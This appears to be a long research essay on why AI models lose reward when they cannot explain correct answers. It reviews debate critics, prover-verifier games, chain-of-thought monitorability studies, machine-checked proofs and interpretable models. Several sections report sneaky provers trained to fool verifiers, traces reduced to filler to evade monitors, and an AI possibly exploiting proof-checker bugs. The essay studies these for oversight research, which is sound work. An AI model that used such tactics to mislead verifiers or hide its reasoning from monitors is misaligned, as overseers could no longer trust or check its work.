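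The Opus debate is about a puzzle in which the solver must work out a rule from examples and draw a grid. The critic noticed that the proposed grid contained a second copy of the input, which a similar example did not. It dropped the objection and approved the grid because it "cannot determine a concrete alternative". The judge noticed the same duplicate, saw that the input appeared only once in every example, and rejected the grid. The critic correctly suspected a flaw and could describe it, but required more proof to object than the judge needed to reject the grid.

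In the gpt-oss debate, the critic opened with only the word "DISAGREE". This verdict was correct, since the program failed its tests. The critic later argued that the program goes wrong when the input is 0. The judge replied that the program handles 0 correctly, and accepted the program. Elasky and colleagues say the judge made up this claim about 0, but the program in the full transcript does have a line for that case. If the judge saw that program, the judge was right to reject the critic's reason but, as a result, ignored a correct verdict.

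In the Qwen and Opus debates, the critic's verdict was wrong, but its notes contained the useful clue. In the gpt-oss debate, the critic reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Three debates are too few to show which is more common, and the overall figures don't settle it. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic itself. That would happen if judges copied the verdict, but it might also happen if they checked the reasons. The high rates of checking favour the second explanation.

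Elasky and colleagues did not compare a verdict alone with the same verdict accompanied by reasons. This would take little work, since they could remove the reasons from their existing openings and run the judge again. It would also help explain the gpt-oss result. If that critic's openings were usually one word long, its judge may have checked less because the openings contained little to check.

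### Following a critic that gives no reasons

A critic's verdict could be useful even without reasons. The figures below follow from Elasky and colleagues' counts of how often each critic was right.

| Critic | Objections that were right | Approvals that were right | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 88% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 74% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 85% | 91% | 27% |
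| gpt-oss-120B | 83% | 79% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67% | 81% | 37% |

Only 26–40% of the answers were wrong, so an objection from any of these critics was strong evidence of an error. A judge who knew a critic's record could reasonably act on its objections without understanding them.

In the hospital, this could remove the articulation penalty. Suppose a copy of the model reviews diagnosis B. Its own diagnosis is A, so it objects to B for every patient of this kind, and it is right 70% of the time. If the doctor rejects B on that objection alone, B earns nothing and A still earns 0.37. Training would then favour A, although nobody has explained why A is more likely. However, the doctor would also reject B for the 30% of patients who have it.

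Approvals are more dangerous for a judge to trust. The Opus and gpt-oss critics approved about half of the wrong answers they saw. A separate model reviewed such mistaken approvals and found that in at least 85% of them the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. A critic's approval may therefore only repeat the proposer's mistake.

Critics can also repeat a mistaken objection after the proposer has answered it. One critic solved a puzzle correctly but misread a 6 in the proposer's identical answer as a 7, then repeated the objection after the proposer quoted the line back. Another left out a step when tracing a correct program and gave the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed this out. A judge can catch both errors by checking the critics' reasons, but will reject two correct answers by following their verdicts alone.

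Following verdicts would be even riskier during training. These critics received no reward, and they were told they would lose if they objected to an answer the judge accepted. A critic rewarded for every rejection may learn to object to everything, as the one in the competition mathematics experiment did, and a judge who follows its verdicts would then reject every answer. Bare verdicts stay informative only if the critic's reward depends on whether the verdicts are correct, which requires someone to find out the correct answer in at least some cases.

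## Training for checkable solutions and its cost in accuracy

Rewarding critics for correct verdicts requires someone to know the correct answers, as have the prover-verifier games run so far. Knowing the answers also lets researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to produce checkable solutions. Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained this way solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, and they called the loss a legibility tax.

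The tax seems to measure the articulation penalty, since a model that has solved a problem but cannot write a convincing solution may gain by giving another answer. But this training could also lower a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to knowledge it cannot explain.

### How the game works

The verifier gives each solution z to a problem x a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1, its estimate of whether the solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues then define the two aims of the game as follows:

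- Completeness: for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v(x, z) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover of the same class, if the solution z is incorrect, then v(x, z) = 0.

"The same class" means models of the same size and design, trained in the same way. The verifier only has to resist being fooled by the kind of model whose answers people want to use, not by every conceivable prover. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can, the game is in equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. The proof assumes a prover that could write any solution, which no real network can, so in practice they looked for models that came close.

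They used models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiments the prover had about 1,000 times the verifier's pretraining compute. The problems came from a set of school mathematics questions, enlarged with 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. Half of the problems went to the verifier and half to the prover. Training then alternated in rounds:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
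2. The verifier learns to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. The prover, told to be either helpful or sneaky, writes solutions to its own half of the problems and learns from the reward.
4. Its solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models go back to their original weights for the next round.

Only the data carries over from round to round. If the verifier accepts a sneaky prover's wrong solution, the next verifier trains on solutions like it, and the prover has to find a different way to mislead. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By round 3, it had learned to multiply Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, and it reached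 75 with no arithmetic errors.

### When a correct solution loses points

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover and got the best results from one they call signed relative convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch. The reward is then:

R = (2c − 1) × (2h − 1) × V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

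Here c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role. A convincing solution, meaning one that scores above the average, therefore gains points if it is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role, and loses points otherwise. Any other solution gets −1, whether or not it is correct. The table shows the results for an invented batch with an average score of 0.5.

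| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward in the helpful role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy to follow | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, easy to follow | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct, hard to follow | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, hard to follow | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

A correct solution that is hard to follow earns less than a wrong one that is easy to follow. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule departs from their theory, in which a solution that fits its role always earns more than one that doesn't. They put convincingness first because it helped training converge.

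In school mathematics the rule may do little harm, because the prover can usually find a solution of the first kind. The hospital's model can't, because it has no convincing case for diagnosis A. Suppose the hospital applies this reward to old patients whose diagnoses it knows, and the case for A always scores below average. Answering A then earns −1 every time. If the case for B scores c points above average, answering B earns 0.3c − 0.7c = −0.4c on average, which is better than −1 when c is less than 2.5. Even if the model were certain of A, it would earn more by arguing for B whenever c was less than 1. So if the reward puts convincingness first, the articulation penalty remains even when the hospital knows the right answers.

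Another of the three rewards puts correctness first. In the helpful role, a correct solution earns the verifier's score and an incorrect one earns −2, which in practice was lower than any score. A model that is certain of an answer will now give it even if its case is weak, but some of the penalty on knowledge it cannot explain remains when it is unsure. For example, if the case for A scores −1 and the case for B scores 1, the model earns more on average by answering B unless it puts the probability of A above 0.75.

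Training went worse with the correctness-first reward. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style and ignore the mathematics. A very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout this training, whereas with the convincingness-first reward its accuracy was close to chance by the last round. Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned the settings thoroughly, so a correctness-first reward may still be workable.

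### What people could check in 45 seconds

As the model trained only on correctness began solving each question in several ways, its solutions grew longer. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at about 80%, compared with about 60% for the model trained in the game. According to OpenAI's summary, the game kept half of the improvement that training on correctness alone had produced.

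To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised model's solutions as on those of a less optimised one. They also took longer, and their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved far fewer problems.

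These results depend on the time limit. Someone with ten minutes might have worked through the long solutions without trouble. The study also left out about a third of the problems in each round, because the researchers had only correct or only incorrect solutions for them, so it provides little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems.

Evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice could have hidden such a trend, or fatigue exaggerated it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

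### The size of the verifier

The results also depended on the verifier's compute relative to the prover's. Training looked similar when the verifier had between 1/1,000 and about 1/60 of the prover's compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced a poor prover whose solutions were hard to read. One solution to a question about ages contains repeated statements that it will define some useful concepts, followed by calculations in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well, but its solutions were again hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool.

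Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suggest a reason for each failure. A very weak verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, however clear they are. A verifier that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily predict. Kim and Lee, who used much smaller models, also saw little improvement in legibility with a verifier a third the size of their usual one.

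The legibility tax depends on the verifier, even for one model and one set of problems. A stronger verifier can accept solutions that a weaker one can't follow, and the developer chooses which verifier the model must satisfy. A hospital has less choice, because its verifiers are doctors with limited knowledge and time.

### What the tax measures

The 20-point loss in school mathematics is unlikely to come from knowledge the model cannot explain. The question about Shawna's father, for example, takes two multiplications, both easy to write down. Kirchner and colleagues chose mathematics because people expect explanations there. They say their method does not suit tasks like recognising a face, since it is hard to say in words why a face belongs to a particular person.

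A more likely cause is that the helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different instructions. The network spends half of its training learning to get answers wrong, and some of this may carry over when it plays the helpful prover. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the shared weights are the reason.

The prover also has no separate place to work through a problem. The verifier reads all of its working as the proof, so anything that helps the prover reach the answer but confuses the verifier lowers its reward. The model trained only on correctness solved each question several times over, which probably helped it catch mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues concede that the lack of a separate place for working may have led them to overestimate the conflict between accuracy and legibility. They suggest letting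 one model reason freely and training another to turn its working into a proof.

The reward may also add to the loss in accuracy, because it is sometimes higher for a convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing right one. The size of the loss also depends on when training stops. Earlier versions of the model trained only for correctness were less accurate and easier to read, but Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose among them.

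Nobody has yet separated these causes. Researchers could train the sneaky role in a separate network, give the helpful prover private space to think, and use a reward that never ranks a wrong solution above a right one. They could then measure how much of the accuracy loss remains, and on which problems. If the model still lost accuracy mainly where its private answer was right and its written solution failed, that would be good evidence that it has knowledge it can't explain. Kirchner and colleagues did train some sneaky provers separately, but used them only to attack the verifiers.

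The tax is the accuracy lost by asking for a checkable solution in addition to a correct answer. It doesn't measure how a judge would do with only the arguments to go on, because known answers shaped both the prover's reward and the verifier's training. Kirchner and colleagues came closer to that case with their remaining reward, which dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. They let each round run until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, which generally took longer in later rounds. Eventually, with some verifiers, the share of correct solutions did not fall that low within the full 8,000 training steps. A judge can therefore learn to withstand a prover rewarded only for convincing it, but these verifiers were still learning from known answers after every round.

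### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tested using one model to solve a problem and another to write the solution for checking. They trained the solver on correctness alone, then left it unchanged. The second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's working, and rewrote the working for a small verifier. A sneaky version of the translator also saw the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

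| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 new problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince | 22.3% |

Translation barely reduced accuracy, with a net difference of one problem. The setup nearly guaranteed this, because the instructions gave the translator the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% did. The instructions also asked the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward checked only the answer.

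In one of the few translations Kim and Lee publish, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The solver works out 126 for the second day and adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator writes that the library lent 42 books and then 126, and gives the answer 168 without the addition. The trained sneaky translator writes almost the same two steps and gives the answer 126. Kim and Lee praise the correct version for getting straight to the point. But the right answer differs from the wrong one by the missing addition, which the untrained translator had included. A single example can't show how common such omissions were. Kim and Lee ran no study with human readers, so it isn't known whether training made the solutions easier to check.

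The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator had to defend its answer anyway. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the faithful translator then does the same job as the sneaky one. Their reward encourages this, perhaps more than they intended. When the solver is wrong, a translation earns −2 if the verifier finds it less convincing than average, and the negative of its standardised score if the verifier finds it more convincing. With four translations per problem, that score can't exceed about 1.7, so an above-average case for a wrong answer always earns more than a below-average one, and catching the error is left to the verifier.

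The 22.3% figure is also hard to compare with Kirchner and colleagues' 60%, because Kim and Lee used different models, a different training algorithm and a somewhat different reward, and they showed the sneaky prover the correct answer. Their gap of about 35 points might reflect a larger tax or less successful training in the same game. They note that the jointly trained model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, and that this could be a main cause of the tax. The translator method gives the solver its own weights, its own reward and room to reason all at once, so its success can't show which of these mattered.

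For the hospital, the main advantage is that the judge's verdict no longer affects the diagnosis. The solver would train on past outcomes and answer A, and the translator would make the best case it could for A. If the doctor accepted answers at the same rates as in the earlier example without an opponent, the doctor would accept a correct diagnosis for 28% of these patients and a wrong one for 9%. If the answer were B, those figures would be 24% and 35%.

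But a translator cannot supply an argument that nobody has. The doctor would still reject a true A for 42% of patients, and the accuracy figures would not show this because they measure only whether an answer is correct, not whether anyone accepts it. To show whether a method has removed the legibility tax, researchers should also report how many answers are both correct and accepted. Kim and Lee do not report this figure.

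### Reading the model's own working

A translator may be unnecessary if people can read the model's original reasoning. Most strong models now write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Developers usually reward the answer and not the trace, so the trace's readability depends on what helps the model reach an answer.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used a Gemini model to grade traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Their definition of legibility is narrower than Kirchner and colleagues'. It measures only whether the person who posed the question could follow the text, so a trace full of mistakes can still be legible. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. To test the grader, the researchers rewrote good traces as nonsense or removed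 important steps, and the scores dropped as they should.

They then graded five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the lapses look like answers without an argument. For a few GPT-OSS 120B traces, the grader reported that the reasoning never mentioned or supported the final answer.

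Emmons and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a model can answer only by writing out its reasoning, and they graded only correct answers. This suits their purpose, which was to see whether necessary reasoning is visible, but it leaves out questions that a model answers by recognition, like the hospital's. The high coverage they found therefore doesn't show that models rarely know things they can't explain. They also did not test whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer, or whether a model could hide its reasoning on purpose.

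Another way to grade a trace is by what a monitor can learn from it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. They score this by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855. In one of their tests, which resembles the hospital example, a model diagnoses patients with and without part of their records, such as the laboratory results. The monitor has to tell from the trace whether that part changed the diagnosis.

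Guan and colleagues followed two large training runs at OpenAI and found that the monitorability of reasoning traces rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a notable dip in the middle of one run. This is compatible with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training on correctness made solutions unreadable, because a strong model acting as monitor can follow long, repetitive text that a person with 45 seconds could not. Two runs are very few, however, and Guan and colleagues still expect that training could eventually teach models to compress their reasoning, especially if developers penalise length.

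In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models on different kinds of task, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The table shows the change in the same monitorability score, averaged over both models.

| Training tasks | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
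| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the highest point each model reached, so chance probably inflates them somewhat. The differences between tasks still suggest that developers can improve traces by choosing different training data, without rewarding readability directly. Gains in monitorability did not track gains in ability, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the prompt. They found no sign that the answers had come to depend more on the trace, so a more monitorable model may be no better at explaining what it knows.

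OpenAI has also described drawbacks of readable traces. For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), it trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of 100, and let each reason for different lengths of time. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match a large model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor because more of its reasoning is in words. But it uses more computing power and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls both drawbacks the "monitorability tax" and gives no single figure for either. It trained each model only once, and one fell well off the trend.

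This tax may be safer than the legibility tax, because it comes from choosing a different model rather than changing how a model trains. Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads might limit its performance and also teach it to hide its intentions. When Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded a model for uninformative reasoning traces, its traces shrank and sometimes consisted of a filler word such as "Weasel". OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on traces. It has also found that current reasoning models struggle to control what their traces contain, even when told that someone is monitoring them, which is some reassurance that the traces aren't written for an audience.

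A readable trace can supplement a translated solution. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their own behaviour, and the reasoning behind the replies gave monitors more information than the replies alone. If that also applies to translated solutions, a judge should be able to consult the original working. This may not always be possible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that some experimental models reason in internal numbers and leave no text to read.

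### Proofs that only a computer has checked

Mathematicians can now check a solution without being able to read it. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a program can verify each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as removing expertise and persuasion from the process. Until recently, writing such proofs was slow work for specialists. In September 2026, Anthropic's models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and two months later they could do it in 30 hours.

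On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, beating a standard approximation even slightly is as hard as solving problems that researchers believe have no fast solution method. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, had certified the proof, but that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the accompanying paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

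Some of her complaints are about the writing, such as irrelevant citations and borrowed results with no explanation of why they apply. A better author could fix these, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises clearer exposition in future releases. Others are about the mathematics, which relies on a strange new construction unlike the ones specialists had been studying. Moshkovitz made progress by asking OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the proof achieves, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. She was using Astra as a translator. If its explanation was wrong, she might misunderstand the proof, but the theorem would still be true, which is an advantage that Kim and Lee's readers lack.

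In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second would take more than six months nonstop. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have failed. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which may take years.

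Formal checking largely removes the legibility tax in mathematics. A developer can reward any proof that passes, however hard to follow, and leave the explanation for later. Two weak points remain, both familiar from prover-verifier games. Lean has had bugs that allowed a proof that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws, much as a sneaky prover exploits a verifier. Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of OpenAI's October results, but four days after the release no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Still, there is far less to check in the statement and its definitions than in the proof.

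Formal checking cannot support a belief that has no proof. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann wrote that his hypothesis was very probably true, and that he had set aside the search for a proof after a few failed attempts. Under a reward based only on proofs, he would have earned nothing for that belief, however well founded it was.

The hospital has no equivalent of Lean, because nobody can define "this patient has A" precisely enough for a program to derive it from a set of records. The closest substitute would be a set of written criteria for A that software applies. Anyone could then check the diagnosis, but it would not use anything the model had learned beyond those criteria.

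## How much is lost when only stated criteria count

If a hospital relied on written criteria for diagnosis A, its loss would depend on how much of its model's accuracy those criteria could reproduce. Statisticians have long argued about the similar question of whether a model that people can understand must predict less accurately than one they can't.

### Must an understandable model be less accurate?

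In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures among people who analyse data. One assumes that a certain kind of process produced the data and fits a model of it, often a simple formula. The other treats the process as unknown and uses any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too heavily on the formulas. The formulas had the advantage of simplicity, but he thought an algorithm had to be complex to be accurate.

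The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that courts and hospitals should use models people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. Her claim is strongest for data that come as a table of meaningful features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, where she argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones.

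Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, defends this view with Breiman's own observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin attributes it to noise. Suppose a hospital tests its models on 1,000 patients and the best one is right for 80% of them. That figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the hospital can't easily tell this model from one that is right for 79%. Many models will fall within that margin, and if simple models can closely imitate complex ones, some of those models will be simple.

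The argument fails if there is little noise or if simple models approximate complex ones poorly. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) claims only that there is no trade-off "in many domains". Even if a simple model exists, people may not be able to find it. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) says that proving one exists is challenging and that finding it may be even harder.

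Equally accurate models can also give different diagnoses for the same patient. A short written rule might match the hospital model's overall accuracy and still give diagnosis B where the model gives A. But the rule and the model would be right equally often across the patients they diagnosed differently, so the hospital would lose no accuracy on average by using the rule it could explain.

A single pixel or word means little, so someone first has to define features of an image or text, such as "irregular border" or "surprising ending". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that some image networks designed to be interpretable were as accurate as unconstrained ones. Some of the interpretable networks compare a new image with earlier cases, and a person can look at the comparison without having a criterion in words.

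Recent results on text help show where accuracy is lost. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score texts on dozens of stated criteria, then used the scores to predict which texts people had preferred. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people passed over. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

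| What people preferred | Weighted sum of criteria | Best of several more complex methods, same criteria | Model trained on the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers that won a bounty | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.738 |
| Programming answers that won a bounty | 0.772 | 0.776 | 0.811 |
| Stories that readers upvoted | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.792 |

Once the texts had been reduced to a table of stated criteria, a weighted sum did about as well as any other method, as Rudin would expect. Most of the loss came from reducing the texts to those criteria. That loss was small for the mathematics answers and large for the stories.

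### Programs, stated criteria and the full text

Spangher and colleagues assembled 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from mathematics, programming, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour, and defined 42 prediction tasks. The judgements were all choices people had made before the study, such as an editor accepting a paper, a jury awarding a prize or readers voting for a joke.

For each task, they aimed to compare three predictors:

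- **Programs** use only checks that software can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
- **Stated criteria** add judgements that someone can put into words. A language model reads the whole text and scores each criterion as met, half met, not met or not applicable.
- **The full model** is a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and people's choices. Spangher and colleagues also trained a version that received the criterion scores, and used whichever did better.

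The articulability gap is the difference in AUC between the full model and the stated criteria. Some choices are easier to predict than others, so Spangher and colleagues also express the gap as a share of what the full model can predict beyond guessing:

share missed = (AUC of full model − AUC of stated criteria) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

One task uses stories that people post on Reddit in response to a writing prompt. The stated criteria include whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud and whether small tensions keep the reader going. Programs reach an AUC of 0.609, stated criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the full model beats it by 0.292. Using only the stated criteria loses 0.127 of that advantage, or about 43%.

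This loss of predictive accuracy gives a rough idea of how much a supervisor might overlook by counting only reasons from a fixed list. It is not yet an articulation penalty, because nobody has rewarded a model for its answers.

### Which judgements lose the most

Spangher and colleagues could measure the gap on 28 of the tasks. The table shows a selection.

| Outcome predicted | Programs | Stated criteria | Full model | Share missed |
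|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Citations of machine learning papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Regulator responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
| Asker accepts a programming answer | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 12% |

In a more detailed analysis of 19 tasks, the criteria missed an average of 39% of what the full model could predict for both academic papers and fiction. The averages for humour, programming, public comments, mathematics and press releases were between 11% and 15%. Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs captured little of what the full model could predict about humour, but criteria such as misdirection before a reveal captured most of it.

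There is a gap even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, because the tasks are about which answers people choose. People choose among correct answers for reasons other than correctness. Checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55, while criteria such as whether the argument was brief and clear reached about 0.65.

Gaps also tended to be larger when an outcome combined more people's judgements, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes for papers, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but they concede in their appendix that the number of judges mostly reflects the type of judgement, since votes come from crowds and prizes from small groups.

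Another proposed explanation is that people who pick winners have to defend their choices, which favours qualities they can name. This fits the psychology of accountability. If so, a small gap could mean that the judges had already stopped rewarding what they couldn't explain. The comparison can't settle this, because prizes were also harder for every model to predict.

What people judged may matter more than how many people judged it. Criteria missed an average of 30% when people judged a whole composition, such as a story or paper, and 13% when they judged a response to a particular question or request. Spangher and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

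For citations, part of the gap came from missing information about other papers. Spangher and colleagues closed 46% of it, without adding any criteria, by giving the criteria model information about how often the most similar papers had been cited. The same kind of information didn't help with jokes. The citation result resembles the hospital's problem, where the evidence for A may be in the archive rather than the patient's file.

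### Missed criteria, weak judges and spurious cues

The gap could mean that the researchers missed some useful criteria, though they searched with four automated methods and drew on a collection of 53,413 criteria from rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. On story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668.

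They also estimated the value of criteria they hadn't found, using a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. Let G be the accuracy gained from the search for additional criteria, and μ the share of proposals in its last round that were new. If the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first, the remaining ones can add at most:

G × μ / (1 − μ)

For stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the missing criteria could add at most about 0.009 and bring the AUC to 0.674, still far below 0.792. For citations, the limit was 0.782, about a tenth below the full model. But on four other tasks, including press releases and the BBC's most-read articles, the limit reached or exceeded the full model's score, so missing criteria could explain the whole gap.

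The estimate can't rule out a rare criterion of exceptional value. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and the researchers acknowledge that an expert might state something their search missed.

A weak judge could also make good criteria look useless. On stories, five judge models produced AUCs from 0.619 to 0.660 with the same criteria, and the most capable judge did best. Rewriting the instructions for each judge helped most with paper acceptance, but the best result there was 0.694, still below the full model's 0.777. The largest judge in these comparisons had only 70 billion parameters, and the researchers left out models trained to reason, so the results are weak evidence about how well today's strongest models could apply the same criteria.

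The judge's direct answers sometimes contained information that its scores on the criteria missed. When the researchers asked it directly about a paper's citations, its answer alone reached an AUC of 0.835. Combining that answer with the criteria gave 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884 in this comparison. This resembles Saunders and colleagues' finding that a model could choose better summaries by its private judgement than a person could using the model's critiques. But the judge may have remembered well-known papers from its training, and on stories its direct answer did worse than the criteria. Spangher and colleagues also withdrew an earlier suggestion that the citation result showed the gap could be put into words, because a yes-or-no answer gives no reason.

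The opposite worry is that the full model looks better than it should because it uses cues unrelated to quality. Timing is a serious problem for the story task, where posting time predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. Among stories posted at similar points in the order, the gap was about 30% smaller.

The researchers used language models and statistical tests to look for such cues. To check that this worked, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and the tests detected it. They also withdrew a task on patents after discovering that the input gave away the outcome. Where they could, they deleted cues from the text or compared only texts that shared them.

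In their strictest test, Spangher and colleagues subtracted from the full model's score everything they could predict from a list of suspected cues. This lowered the model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737 on stories and from 0.884 to 0.773 on citations, but it still beat the stated criteria on both. Of the other 11 tasks, it stayed ahead only on public comments, where its lead was within the margin of error. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining ten results uninformative, because the subtraction also removes real quality that happens to accompany a cue. For example, longer stories may also be better ones.

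That is a fair reason not to count those ten results against the gap, but they don't support it either. In a less strict test, the full model improved on the criteria and cues combined by 0.099 on stories, but by only 0.013 on mathematics bounties and 0.006 on programming bounties. The evidence for a large gap is therefore good for fiction and citations but much weaker elsewhere.

The gap is whatever the full model learns that Spangher and colleagues' criteria don't reproduce. They tried to rule out explanations other than tacit knowledge, but they don't claim to have proved that any of the gap is tacit. It could include knowledge that people can state but that nobody wrote down for this study.

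### When the two models choose differently

Spangher and colleagues compared the full model with the stated criteria on 56,901 pairs of papers in which one paper had more citations by their measure. The two disagreed on about 27% of the pairs, and in those cases the full model was right 4.4 times as often. This ratio is mostly another way of expressing the gap in AUC, which already measures how often a model ranks such pairs correctly.

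Choices among texts that really competed with one another are more informative. Each model picked one of the stories written for the same prompt, or one of the answers to the same question, and the researchers checked whether its pick was one that people had preferred.

| Choice | Random pick | Stated criteria | Full model | Only the full model right : only the criteria right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
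| Popular story for a prompt | 54% | 67% | 73% | 101 : 69 |
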